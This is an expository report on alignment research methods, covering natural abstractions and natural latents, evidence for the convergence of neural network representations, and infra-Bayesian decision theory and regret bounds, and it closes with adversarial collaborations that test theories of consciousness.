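Wentworth thinks that, for most things, only a tiny part of the full description matters far away, and that this part matches the concepts people use, such as "tree". A gardener at the far end of the allotments can see that there is a walnut tree by the gate, how tall it is and whether it is in leaf, but the exact position of each leaf makes no difference to her. Wentworth expects a wide variety of minds to learn approximately the same concepts.

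Different minds would arrive at the same abstractions because none of them can keep track of everything, and most details are lost before they affect anything else. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not what each of its hairs is doing. A dog chasing the cat has a different goal but needs the same two facts.

If Wentworth is right, alignment would be much easier, because an AI system would already have concepts for many of the things people care about, and its designers would only have to make those things its goals. That could still be hard, because a system can have a concept of human welfare without aiming to promote it.

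Part of the evidence that persuades Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell is how well minds already understand each other. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they note that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they hear it. They also cite the recognisable human concepts that researchers have found inside neural networks, and engineers' success in merging different networks.

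### A summary that two parts of the world share

Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics is about latents, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. They call a latent natural over some parts of the world if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent given the latent, so once you know the latent, you can learn nothing more about one part from another. The second is redundancy, which means that you can work out the latent from each part alone.

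The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets both. A thermometer in any corner gives the same reading, and once you know the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one corner tells you almost nothing more about those in another.

An example from Wentworth and Lorell shows how rough the approximation can be. They imagine someone flipping a biased coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. She doesn't know the bias, so she starts by treating every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They measure her uncertainty as entropy in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit and an outcome she is sure of has 0.

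The exact bias meets the mediation condition perfectly. If she knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the first run can't help her predict the second. But she can't recover the exact bias from one run, only estimate it to within about 0.03.

She can much more easily recover which side came up more often in the first run. She can read it off that run, and the second run nearly always gives the same answer. The two answers are likely to differ only if the chance of heads is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers about 6% of the possible biases, and within it she has roughly 1 bit of uncertainty, so her average uncertainty should be about 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's exact calculation gives 0.058.

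However, the more common side is a poor mediator. If someone knows only that heads came up more often, learning whether it came up 510 times or 900 would still change her prediction for the second run. The table compares three summaries. Only the 0.058 and the 0.03 come from the paper, and the other figures are rough calculations. The two runs share about 3.9 bits of information in total.

| Summary | Shared information it leaves unexplained | Uncertainty about it after seeing one run |
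|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | None | She knows it only to within about 0.03 |
| Which tenth of the scale the bias is in (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) | About 1 bit | About 0.3 bits |
| The more common side in the first run | About 2.9 bits | 0.058 bits from the second run |

A finer summary explains more but is harder to recover. Longer runs help only slowly. They share more information, but a second run always adds about half a bit to the information about the bias that an equally long first run provides.

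An exact natural latent exists only when each part completely determines some shared fact and the parts are otherwise independent. For example, two copies of a newspaper have the same headline, but their coffee stains are unrelated. Few things in nature meet these conditions exactly, so the theory is useful only if it also works when they hold approximately.

### Translating between two models of the world

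Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's model contains her concept, whatever latents he uses.

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that a latent that mediates between the parts determines any latent you can recover from each part. This is because the parts are connected only through the mediator. If both copies of the newspaper carry the headline, it must have reached them through the mediator, so anyone who knows the mediator knows the headline.

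In the approximate version, the uncertainty about the recoverable latent, given the mediator, is at most

ε_med + 2 × ε_red

Here ε_med is the information the parts still share once you know the mediator, and ε_red is the uncertainty about the recoverable latent after seeing one part. For the coin, the bias is the mediator and the more common side is the recoverable latent. ε_med is 0 and ε_red is 0.058, so someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often. Tracking the errors more carefully halves this bound to 0.058 bits.

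So if Alice's latent meets both conditions, any mediator Bob uses will determine it. His mediator may contain more information than her latent, but it can't leave out her concept.

They also prove that no weaker condition gives Alice this guarantee. Bob's latent might be a complete record of the first part. This always counts as a mediator, because someone who has the whole first part can't learn anything more about the second by looking at the first again. His latent could also be a complete record of the second part. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to recover it from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

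If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same parts, each latent determines the other, up to the errors. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this result to check whether a concept will carry over to a new theory. A concept that is natural over some part of the world should carry over to any later theory that makes the same predictions there and explains how the parts are connected. That would help with the differences in vocabulary that Kuhn described, at least where the rival theories agree on the observations.

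The guarantee depends on Alice and Bob making the same predictions, dividing the world into the same parts, and each having latents that fully explain the connection between those parts. It also doesn't ensure that Alice's model contains a natural latent.

### A theorem that failed and a new proof

Wentworth and Lorell use two versions of the redundancy condition. In the deterministic version, which the 2025 paper uses, you can work out the latent from either part alone. In the stochastic version, you may remain unsure of the latent, as long as seeing the second part gives you no more information about it. Suppose the latent is a newspaper's headline together with the result of a private coin toss. Reading one copy of the newspaper leaves you 1 bit short of knowing the latent, and reading another copy doesn't help, so the latent meets only the stochastic version. Without the coin toss, it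 would also meet the deterministic one.

They wanted to prove that something like dropping the toss is always possible. In August 2025 they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The theorem was that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors also exists. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it.

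The proof relied on a result they had published the day before, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They claimed that if the latent is replaced with one drawn at random from its distribution given the first part alone, the new latent still approximately meets the redundancy condition for the second part. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that this was wrong. Lorell soon proved a similar result using a different measure of error, but the theorem remained unproven, and Wentworth and Lorell added a note saying they couldn't repair its proof. The theorems about Alice and Bob don't use the faulty step.

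In August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof, which he had produced with the help of AI models and checked in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Another researcher, who had already written out the conjecture independently, confirmed that the proof worked for that version too.

The new theorem limits the total error of the deterministic latent to at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. The failed proof had given a factor of 9. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, a factor of 9 would guarantee a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.009 bits. A factor of 1,771 allows about 1.8 bits, which would be useless for many purposes. Other researchers soon reduced the factor to 96. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true value is about 2, so the theorem may become practical if someone proves a bound near that.

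### What the critics said in 2023

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's work in 2023, after checking with him that they had understood it. They thought the subject was important but disagreed with his claim that the core of the theory was about 80% settled.

Their most serious objection was that the mathematics covers how much information a mind has but not how the mind stores it. Some functions scramble a number without losing any information, and are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The result contains the same information as the number but is no help in recovering it. Two minds could therefore have the same abstractions in the mathematical sense and still be unable to understand each other. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap and said he was working on it.

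They also argued that what counts as redundant depends on how you describe a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. You can work out which side from either particle's position, so that information is redundant. If you instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, you can work out the side only from the centre of mass, so the information is no longer redundant.

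Wentworth replied that physics favours one way of dividing up the world, because things mostly affect what is near them. One critic doubted this, since physicists often describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass. Wentworth's answer may work for trees and gears, but a theory of which concepts are natural is less impressive if someone has to choose the natural parts first.

Another objection was that the theorems described what happens at an infinite distance. Most useful concepts are like the speed of a gear, which you can tell from across the room but not from another galaxy. Wentworth agreed with this too. He also accepted that he had gone too far in calling one of his main claims basically proven, and told the critics that a proof he had announced in 2022 was incorrect. The proof was meant to show that once you know an abstraction, the remaining details follow a simple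 family of probability distributions. He now thought there was an 80% chance that this claim was false.

Finally, the critics worried that there had been so few experiments. Wentworth had developed the theory to test the hypothesis, but two years after he announced the project there had been no major test. He replied that he had run some small experiments, and that it was hard to know whether he was measuring the right thing for the details he was still working out.

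His later work answers some of this. *Natural Latents: The Math* introduced a version of the theory that handles approximation, and the error terms in the 2025 paper apply to finite systems such as 2,000 coin flips. The theory now explicitly assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the choice of parts. The problem of how minds store information remains, because Wentworth and Lorell's translation is possible only in principle.

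### Do neural networks converge?

Most recent tests of whether different networks learn the same things concern a related idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed it in 2024. They suggested that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. Wentworth and Lorell cite their paper as evidence of convergence. *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the area, lists the paper among the area's outputs and estimates that between 1 and 10 researchers work in the area full-time.

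A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers. The fifth number in one network has no particular connection with the fifth number in another, so researchers compare how items relate to each other within each network. One common measure is neighbour overlap. Suppose researchers show 1,000 photographs to one network and give their captions to another. For each item, they list the ten other items that each network represents most similarly. If the two lists share four items, the score is 0.4. Unrelated networks would average about 0.01.

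Other measures, called global, compare how the networks arrange the whole set. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, calculates how similar every pair of items is in each network and then compares the two sets of results.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and reports that networks that do better on practical tasks also tend to be more alike. But it also notes that different measures give inconsistent results and that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging on.

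The main challenge came from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026), which showed that large networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so larger networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

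Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is due to chance, and they measured the real scores against it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the rise in similarity with network size then largely disappeared for CKA and two other global measures, but remained clear for neighbour overlap and two related measures. Larger networks were more alike in which items they represented as neighbours, but not in the distances between items.

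Even this correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, tested dozens of vision and language networks and thousands of runs of simpler theoretical models. They found that the correction can remove the rise in CKA because of how it treats the best match over all layers. They think the existing evidence doesn't settle whether networks are converging globally. They agree that Huh and colleagues' evidence came from neighbour overlap, which is a much weaker kind of agreement than Huh and colleagues' hypothesis claims.

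Researchers are also looking beyond pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies neighbour overlap to systems that predict how a scene will change when an agent acts. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines whether the factors thought to make networks more alike, such as size and training, also make them more like human brains. This is closer to Wentworth's claim that people and machines share concepts.

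### Evidence for a neighbouring claim

Convergence between networks tests a claim close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but Wentworth also predicts what minds will converge on and why. Neighbour overlap can't show whether two networks are alike because they both track the information that matters far away or for some other reason.

Networks may also converge because they mostly learn from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write, and because engineers train them in similar ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a modest reading on which networks converge only on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. It also warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation.

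Suppose convergence is 90% likely if Wentworth is right and 70% likely if he is wrong, because networks are trained on similar data in similar ways. Someone who gives his hypothesis a 50% chance should raise it to only 56% if she learns that networks converge, but lower it to 25% if she learns that they don't. These numbers are made up, but they show that such a test can lower confidence in the hypothesis more than it can raise it.

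Evidence from comparing networks may not count much against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about a wide variety of minds, not all minds. A supporter can treat any two networks that differ as exceptions. In 2023 the critics described the evidence as mixed. In one study, for example, networks with the same design that saw the same data in the same order still learned to solve a mathematical task in different ways.

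Natural latents allow a more direct test. Wentworth and Lorell think stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to find in a dataset by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Researchers could find these latents without looking at any network and record them as predictions. They could then train several networks on the data and check whether each one represents the latents in an easily readable form. A network that predicted the data well but had no readable trace of the latents would count against the idea that natural latents are the concepts minds use. It wouldn't refute the theorems, since the network might still contain the information in scrambled form.

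### What an outsider could use

An outsider shares a problem with Wentworth if she wants to know whether people will be able to understand the concepts that advanced AI systems use. The answer would be useful to many alignment researchers. A shard theorist would still ask which of those concepts a system cares about, and an infra-Bayesian would still ask how a system should act when none of its hypotheses is true.

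Other researchers can easily read the published results. Anyone who accepts the definitions can check a proof, and Gillen and Harwood needed only about two months to find the mistake in a result that Wentworth and Lorell believed. Researchers can also inspect networks and similarity scores. But Wentworth told his critics that he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, not all of it in a form that others could judge. He can use the evidence they can't judge to guide his own choices, but they can't use it to guide theirs.

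Both sides score proofs in the same way, because a proof with an invalid step fails whatever anyone thinks of the theory. Experiments on networks are harder to score. The same networks can seem to converge on one measure and not on another, and the theorems don't determine which measure to use. They limit the uncertainty about one latent given another, and neither neighbour overlap nor CKA measures that uncertainty.

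Feedback on the mathematics is quick, and new studies of convergence came out every few months in 2026. But these studies cover today's networks, and the hypothesis matters most for more capable systems. Wentworth's argument gives some reason to expect convergence to continue, since a more capable system still can't track everything. If it tracks much finer detail than people can, though, its concepts may be natural and still too complex for them to understand, and nobody can measure that until such a system exists.

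## Infra-Bayesianism and the evidence its proponents accept

Wentworth expects different minds to share concepts because no mind can keep track of everything. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel start from the same limitation but ask how such a mind should make decisions. Infra-Bayesianism is their answer, and nearly all the evidence for it so far is mathematical.

### An agent smaller than its world

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each of its hypotheses about its world and revises the probabilities as results come in. The usual guarantees that it will learn to choose well assume that one of those hypotheses is exactly true, an assumption learning theorists call realizability.

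In a simulation, the modeller can ensure the assumption holds. It almost certainly fails for an AI system in the real world, because the system could not contain a complete description of a world that includes the system itself, along with people and other systems that may be just as complex.

Appel, writing as Diffractor, argues in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) that an agent can still hope to learn some property of its world. For example, an agent might read a long string of digits in which every second digit is 0 and the rest follow a rule too complicated for it to work out. It could learn that every second digit is 0, which is useful even though it doesn't determine the other digits.

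Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can leave things open in this way. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. In the simplest case, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, called a credal set. It doesn't specify which distribution in the set applies, or whether the same one will apply next time.

### The worst-case rule

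Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. An agent can take either a sure 0.45 or a bet that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails.

A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior treats every chance in that range as equally likely, so it values the bet at the average, 0.55, and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent values each option at the lowest expected payoff that any distribution in the set allows. It therefore values the bet at 0.4 and takes the sure 0.45.

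Appel describes this as playing against "Murphy", an imaginary opponent who always picks the worst distribution in the set. Murphy stands for Knightian uncertainty, uncertainty that nobody has good grounds to put a probability on.

If the agent could also bet on tails, it would do better by choosing its bet at random. Betting on heads guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.4 and betting on tails only 0.3, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives 0.5 whatever the first coin's chance of heads. The agent should therefore turn down the sure 0.45. A Bayesian agent never needs to randomise, because some single option is always at least as good.

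People often bet as if they followed the worst-case rule. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), describes two urns of 100 balls. One has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has an unknown mixture. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on red as highly as one that pays $100 on black, but they value both less if the ball comes from the second urn. A Bayesian's prices for the two bets on an urn must add up to $100, so no prior can explain the lower prices for both bets on the second urn. Someone who followed the worst-case rule and thought only that the share of red balls was between 0.4 and 0.6 would pay $40 for either bet. This shows that the rule describes some people's choices, but not that those choices are wise.

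There is a better argument for the rule when the world can react to the agent. In an example invented for this report, the agent faces the first coin repeatedly and sees every toss. It considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is always 0.4 or always 0.7. In fact the chance is 0.4 whenever it bets and 0.7 whenever it doesn't.

A Bayesian agent that takes the sure option sees many heads, becomes confident that the chance of heads is 0.7, and starts betting. It then sees fewer heads, loses confidence and stops. This cycle repeats forever, with the agent betting about 49% of the time and earning about 0.425 a round, less than the 0.45 it would earn by never betting. More data don't help because both its hypotheses are false. The hypothesis that the chance is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7 is true, and an agent following the worst-case rule would earn 0.45 every round.

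### Regret against a guarantee

Kosoy and Appel judge a learning algorithm by its regret, but they measure regret differently from most bandit theorists. Their comparison is with the best reward per round that an agent could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start:

regret = number of rounds × best guaranteed reward − expected total reward

They calculate the expected total for the worst behaviour of the world that the hypothesis allows.

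Suppose the hypothesis is "between 0.4 and 0.7", the coin's chance of heads is 0.7 throughout, and the agent takes the sure option 1,000 times. It earns 450, the guaranteed amount, so its regret on this measure is zero. But it loses 250 compared with an agent that bet every time. Kosoy acknowledges that hers is a "weaker notion of regret" and describes it as a trade-off for assuming less about the world.

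### Updating without breaking a plan

An agent that uses the worst-case rule can easily contradict itself when it learns something. In one of Appel's examples, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two games it is playing. In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

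The agent should say "tails" after tails, since this helps in the first game and does no harm in the second. It also needs a plan for heads. The table gives each plan's expected reward before the toss.

| What it plans to say after heads | First game | Second game | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

If the agent can't randomise, it should plan to say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent forgets about the other branch, the two answers look equally good, because each scores 1 in one game and 0 in the other. The agent then has no reason to stick to its plan.

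Appel and Kosoy solve this by having the agent remember what it stood to gain if the coin had landed tails. They attach two numbers to each distribution, a scale λ and an added amount b, and value an option at

λ × expected reward + b

Here λ is 0.5, the chance of what the agent saw. The added amount is 0.5 in the first game and 0.25 in the second, which is what the tails branch contributed. The agent then gets the same numbers as in the table and says "tails" as planned. The full rule also rescales the results, which doesn't change the choice. If every hypothesis is a single distribution and the agent puts ordinary probabilities on the hypotheses, the rule becomes Bayes's rule.

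### Predictors of the agent's choices

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor guesses what an agent will do before the agent chooses. A transparent box always contains $1. A closed box contains $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Once the boxes are filled, taking both always gives $1 more. But if the predictor is good, agents who take only the closed box usually find $10 in it.

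An ordinary worst-case agent would take both boxes, because the worst case is an empty closed box. Appel and Kosoy originally avoided this with the Nirvana trick. They list one environment for each possible guess and add a rule that an agent who proves the guess wrong gets an infinite reward. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he never picks an environment where the agent would get that reward.

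| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take both | $11 | $1 | $1 |
| Take one box, with the trick | $10 | Infinite | $10 |
| Take both, with the trick | Infinite | $1 | $1 |

With the trick, the agent takes one box. Infinite rewards make the mathematics awkward, and a version with finite rewards covers fewer problems. Appel later wrote that the trick, which had been a "weird hack that happens to work", now followed naturally from a more elegant version of the theory.

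In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an infra-Bayesian agent on this problem with predictors of different accuracy. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns $9 on average and taking both earns $2. The agent correctly switched from two boxes to one at 55% accuracy, where the two choices earn the same on average.

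The agent had nothing to learn, however, because the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. An agent that picks whichever choice people tend to earn more from would also take one box. Aryal and colleagues say that such an agent is right for the wrong reason and can go wrong in similar problems, but it would score the same here.

### A bound and its assumptions

Theorists already had good algorithms for choosing between two options, as in the coin example, in a world that changes unpredictably. Kosoy's thesis is about problems with too many options to try one by one.

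In one of her examples, a city sets the length of its traffic lights every day to keep drivers' waiting time low. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average total number of these trips is fixed but unknown, while the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Each hypothesis therefore specifies the average total but not the split.

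Kosoy proves that, for problems of this kind, the regret of her algorithm after N rounds grows roughly as √N. If the city runs it for 100 times as many days, total regret grows about 10 times, so regret per day falls to about a tenth. The proof makes four assumptions:

1. Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of an option.
2. The restrictions are equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 600 a day", and not inequalities, such as "at least 600".
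3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome, so it never curves downwards, and it doesn't change too sharply.
4. A limited number of unknown quantities describe all the hypotheses, and the equations depend on them linearly.

One of the hypotheses must also be true, but this is much easier to satisfy when a hypothesis can leave some things unspecified. The second assumption rules out hypotheses like "the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7" when the agent sees only heads or tails. Kosoy adopted it because it makes the proof much easier, and because some simple problems with inequalities are very hard to learn.

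The full bound, leaving out logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with N, is

(R/S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √N

where Z is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, W is the number of equations, and R and S describe the geometry of the problem. S is small when the outcomes that a hypothesis allows barely touch the set of possible outcomes, and the bound is then large. Kosoy also proves that any bound of this kind has to depend on Z, R and S in some way.

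Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reduced Z² to Z, so doubling the number of dimensions now doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it. They also extended the theory to tasks with several steps, such as a game that the agent plays many times, assuming a limited number of situations and actions and a limit on the total reward in each game. When the number of games grows 1,000-fold, their bound for such tasks grows about 32-fold, compared with 100-fold for an earlier bound.

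Their algorithm for learning which hypotheses hold works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who gains money when the market's predictions conflict with that hypothesis and the hypothesis is right. Another bettor gains when the market's predicted reward is too high. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then keep winning forever, so the predictions can't stay badly wrong or too optimistic.

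### What its proponents count as progress

Infra-Bayesianism is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which tries to build a mathematical theory of learning agents that alignment researchers can use. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, by Brittany Gelb (2025), presents infra-Bayesianism as a response to situations where an agent can't initially consider the true environment possible. Another branch, infra-Bayesian physicalism, deals with how an agent should form beliefs about a physical world that it is part of. Kosoy discusses it with Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

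Progress in this programme mostly means better theorems. The 2020 posts set out what a theory should do, such as update without breaking plans, and then gave definitions that met those requirements. The next step was an algorithm with a proven bound on its regret. Kosoy's thesis ended with a list of open problems. Within about a year, Appel and Kosoy had addressed two of them by improving the dependence on Z and extending the theory to tasks with several steps.

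Other specialists have checked some of this work. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), a version of the thesis, and the Conference on Learning Theory accepted *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Peer review at these venues is good evidence that the theorems are correct and interesting to learning theorists, but much weaker evidence that they will help with alignment.

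Experiments came last, with a program that Aryal and colleagues describe as the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. They first checked that the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one when it had no Knightian uncertainty. They then gave it two options whose chances of success could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. It always chose the second, which has the better worst case. The Bayesian agents they compared it with did worse, but only because each started out certain of one extreme possibility. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second option.

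### The cost of caution

A more informative experiment had two options that paid off 30% and 70% of the time. The agents had to find out which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better option also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, and the infra-Bayesian agent simply treated both kinds of world as possible. These are the results for agents that always chose what looked best at the time:

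| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Regret here is the ordinary kind, which measures how much worse an agent does than one that knows everything about the world. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior suffered, but it did no better than the Bayesian agent with the right prior. It did badly in the mostly safe worlds, where it lost 39.6. The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 choices, in which an agent could lose at most 40 in a safe world, so it must have chosen the worse option almost every time.

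Appel and Kosoy reply to the charge of pessimism that an algorithm with low regret on every hypothesis in its list must do well on the most favourable true hypothesis. If the list for the coin includes "between 0.6 and 0.7" as well as "between 0.4 and 0.7", and the chance is always 0.65, both hypotheses are true. The algorithm must then average nearly 0.6 or more in the long run, so it can't settle for 0.45.

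This is a good reply when the agent can safely find out which hypotheses are true. Aryal's agent treated "safe" and "risky" as one open question, so it never tried to settle it. Even an agent with "safe" as a separate hypothesis would have to test the option that might be trapped. The published figures imply a 1% chance of catastrophe on each try, which leaves about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tries without one. In both settings with regret bounds, the agent also gets a fresh start after every round or game, but many of the disasters that alignment researchers worry about can't be undone.

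### Computation and trained networks

Neither regret paper deals with how much computation its algorithm needs. Kosoy lists this as an open problem, and Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for tasks with several steps is not efficient. They don't know whether an efficient algorithm could match its regret. This gap matters more here than in most theories, because infra-Bayesianism starts from the fact that an agent has less computing power than its world. An algorithm that needs an impractical amount of computation would solve only part of that problem.

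Proponents can reply that theorists often learn what is possible before they learn how to do it efficiently. Aryal's agent is also practical to run, because it stores only the few distributions in each set that can be the worst case. But it handles only a limited number of outcomes and a small number of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't have the √N guarantee.

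The theory is also far from the neural networks that engineers train today. A trained network doesn't come with a list of hypotheses, and nobody has shown that training would make one follow the worst-case rule. Aryal and colleagues say that combining their method with function approximation, which is what neural networks do, remains an open problem. Appel and Kosoy suggest household robots, self-driving cars and investment software as possible applications, since in each case some things are predictable and others, such as people's behaviour, are not. So far nobody has applied the theory to any of them.

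### Who could use a regret bound

Kosoy shares a problem with learning theorists who want algorithms that work in unpredictable settings. She and Appel improved a bound from researchers studying how several agents learn together, whose work did not require an interest in alignment. She has less in common with people who want to know what a trained network values, because her agents are given their reward function from the start.

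Anyone with the right mathematics can read the results. Aryal's team, which didn't include Kosoy or Appel, turned the definitions into a working program and published the code. But few people have the mathematics. Appel warned in 2020 that readers would need to learn a series of new concepts, and he and Kosoy now direct newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

Everyone scores a proof the same way, but they may disagree about what it is worth. Someone who cares about average performance would say the cautious agent in the coin example lost 250, while Kosoy would say it lost nothing. She and Appel have a good reason for their measure, because in some multi-step tasks any algorithm's regret compared with the best choice in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of the task. An outsider can use Aryal's experiments without accepting that measure, because Aryal also reports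 ordinary regret and how often catastrophes happened.

Specialists can check a new theorem within months, soon enough for other theorists to build on it. Finding out whether infra-Bayesianism helps with alignment takes much longer. The first posts appeared in 2020 and the first working agent in 2026, and that agent chose between two options or two boxes. A researcher who has to decide this year between working on infra-Bayesianism and on trained networks can't wait to see how the theory does on larger problems.

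## Consciousness research: rival theories tested on agreed predictions

Shard theorists, natural abstractions researchers and infra-Bayesians each produce results that matter mostly to their own side. Consciousness researchers have had a similar problem for decades, and some have tried to solve it by designing experiments with their rivals.

Consciousness researchers want to know how brain activity gives rise to experiences such as seeing a face or tasting coffee. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a broader count in 2024 that found more than 200. Each theory has its own supporters and evidence. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that whether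 a study supports a theory often depends on the methods the researchers chose.

In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation began a series of adversarial collaborations to reduce the number of consciousness theories, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a contest of consciousness theories really proved* (2023). In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design a study together and agree on what each theory predicts before the data come in.

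### Two theories of consciousness

According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain amplifies information about it and broadcasts that information across a wide network. Supporters call this sudden amplification "ignition" and think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to it.

Supporters of integrated information theory start from what experience is like and ask what kind of physical system could produce it. They conclude that a network is conscious to the extent that it influences itself as a single whole, and they measure this with a quantity called phi. They think phi is probably highest towards the back of the brain, where neurons have dense local connections laid out like a grid.

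Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the core of either theory is difficult to test directly. But the two camps also disagreed about which parts of the brain matter, and researchers can test that.

### Agreeing on the test

The collaborators first met in Seattle in March 2018, according to the consortium's website (ARC-COGITATE, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Stanislas Dehaene represented the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented integrated information theory. Three neutral researchers, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, designed the collaboration and led what became the Cogitate Consortium. Both camps put their names to the plan, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions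 of global neuronal workspace*.

The group registered three pairs of predictions in advance, along with the results that would count as a failure and what each outcome would mean.

1. **Content.** Researchers should be able to tell from brain activity what a person is seeing. The workspace side said that this had to work for the prefrontal cortex. The integrated information side said that it would work best for the back of the brain, and that adding prefrontal data would not help.
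2. **Duration.** The integrated information side expected activity at the back of the brain to last as long as the person saw the picture. The workspace side expected the prefrontal cortex to ignite briefly when the picture appeared and again when it disappeared.
3. **Connection.** The integrated information side expected areas that respond to faces or objects to stay in synchrony with the areas that handle the first stages of vision. The workspace side expected them to synchronise briefly with the prefrontal cortex instead.

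The group also agreed that some predictions mattered more than others. For example, integrated information theory could survive a failed prediction about content, because the theory is about information that exists for the network itself, which an outsider may not be able to read.

### The experiment

All 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letter-like symbols one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and watched for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. The pictures were large, clear and in the centre of the screen, so neither side could blame a failed prediction on pictures that people had barely seen.

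The consortium used three recording methods because each has a weakness. Functional MRI (120 people) shows where the brain is active but responds slowly. Magnetoencephalography, or MEG (102 people), measures the brain's magnetic fields and is fast, but locates activity less precisely. The other 34 people were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. These electrodes are fast and precise but cover only the places where surgeons put them.

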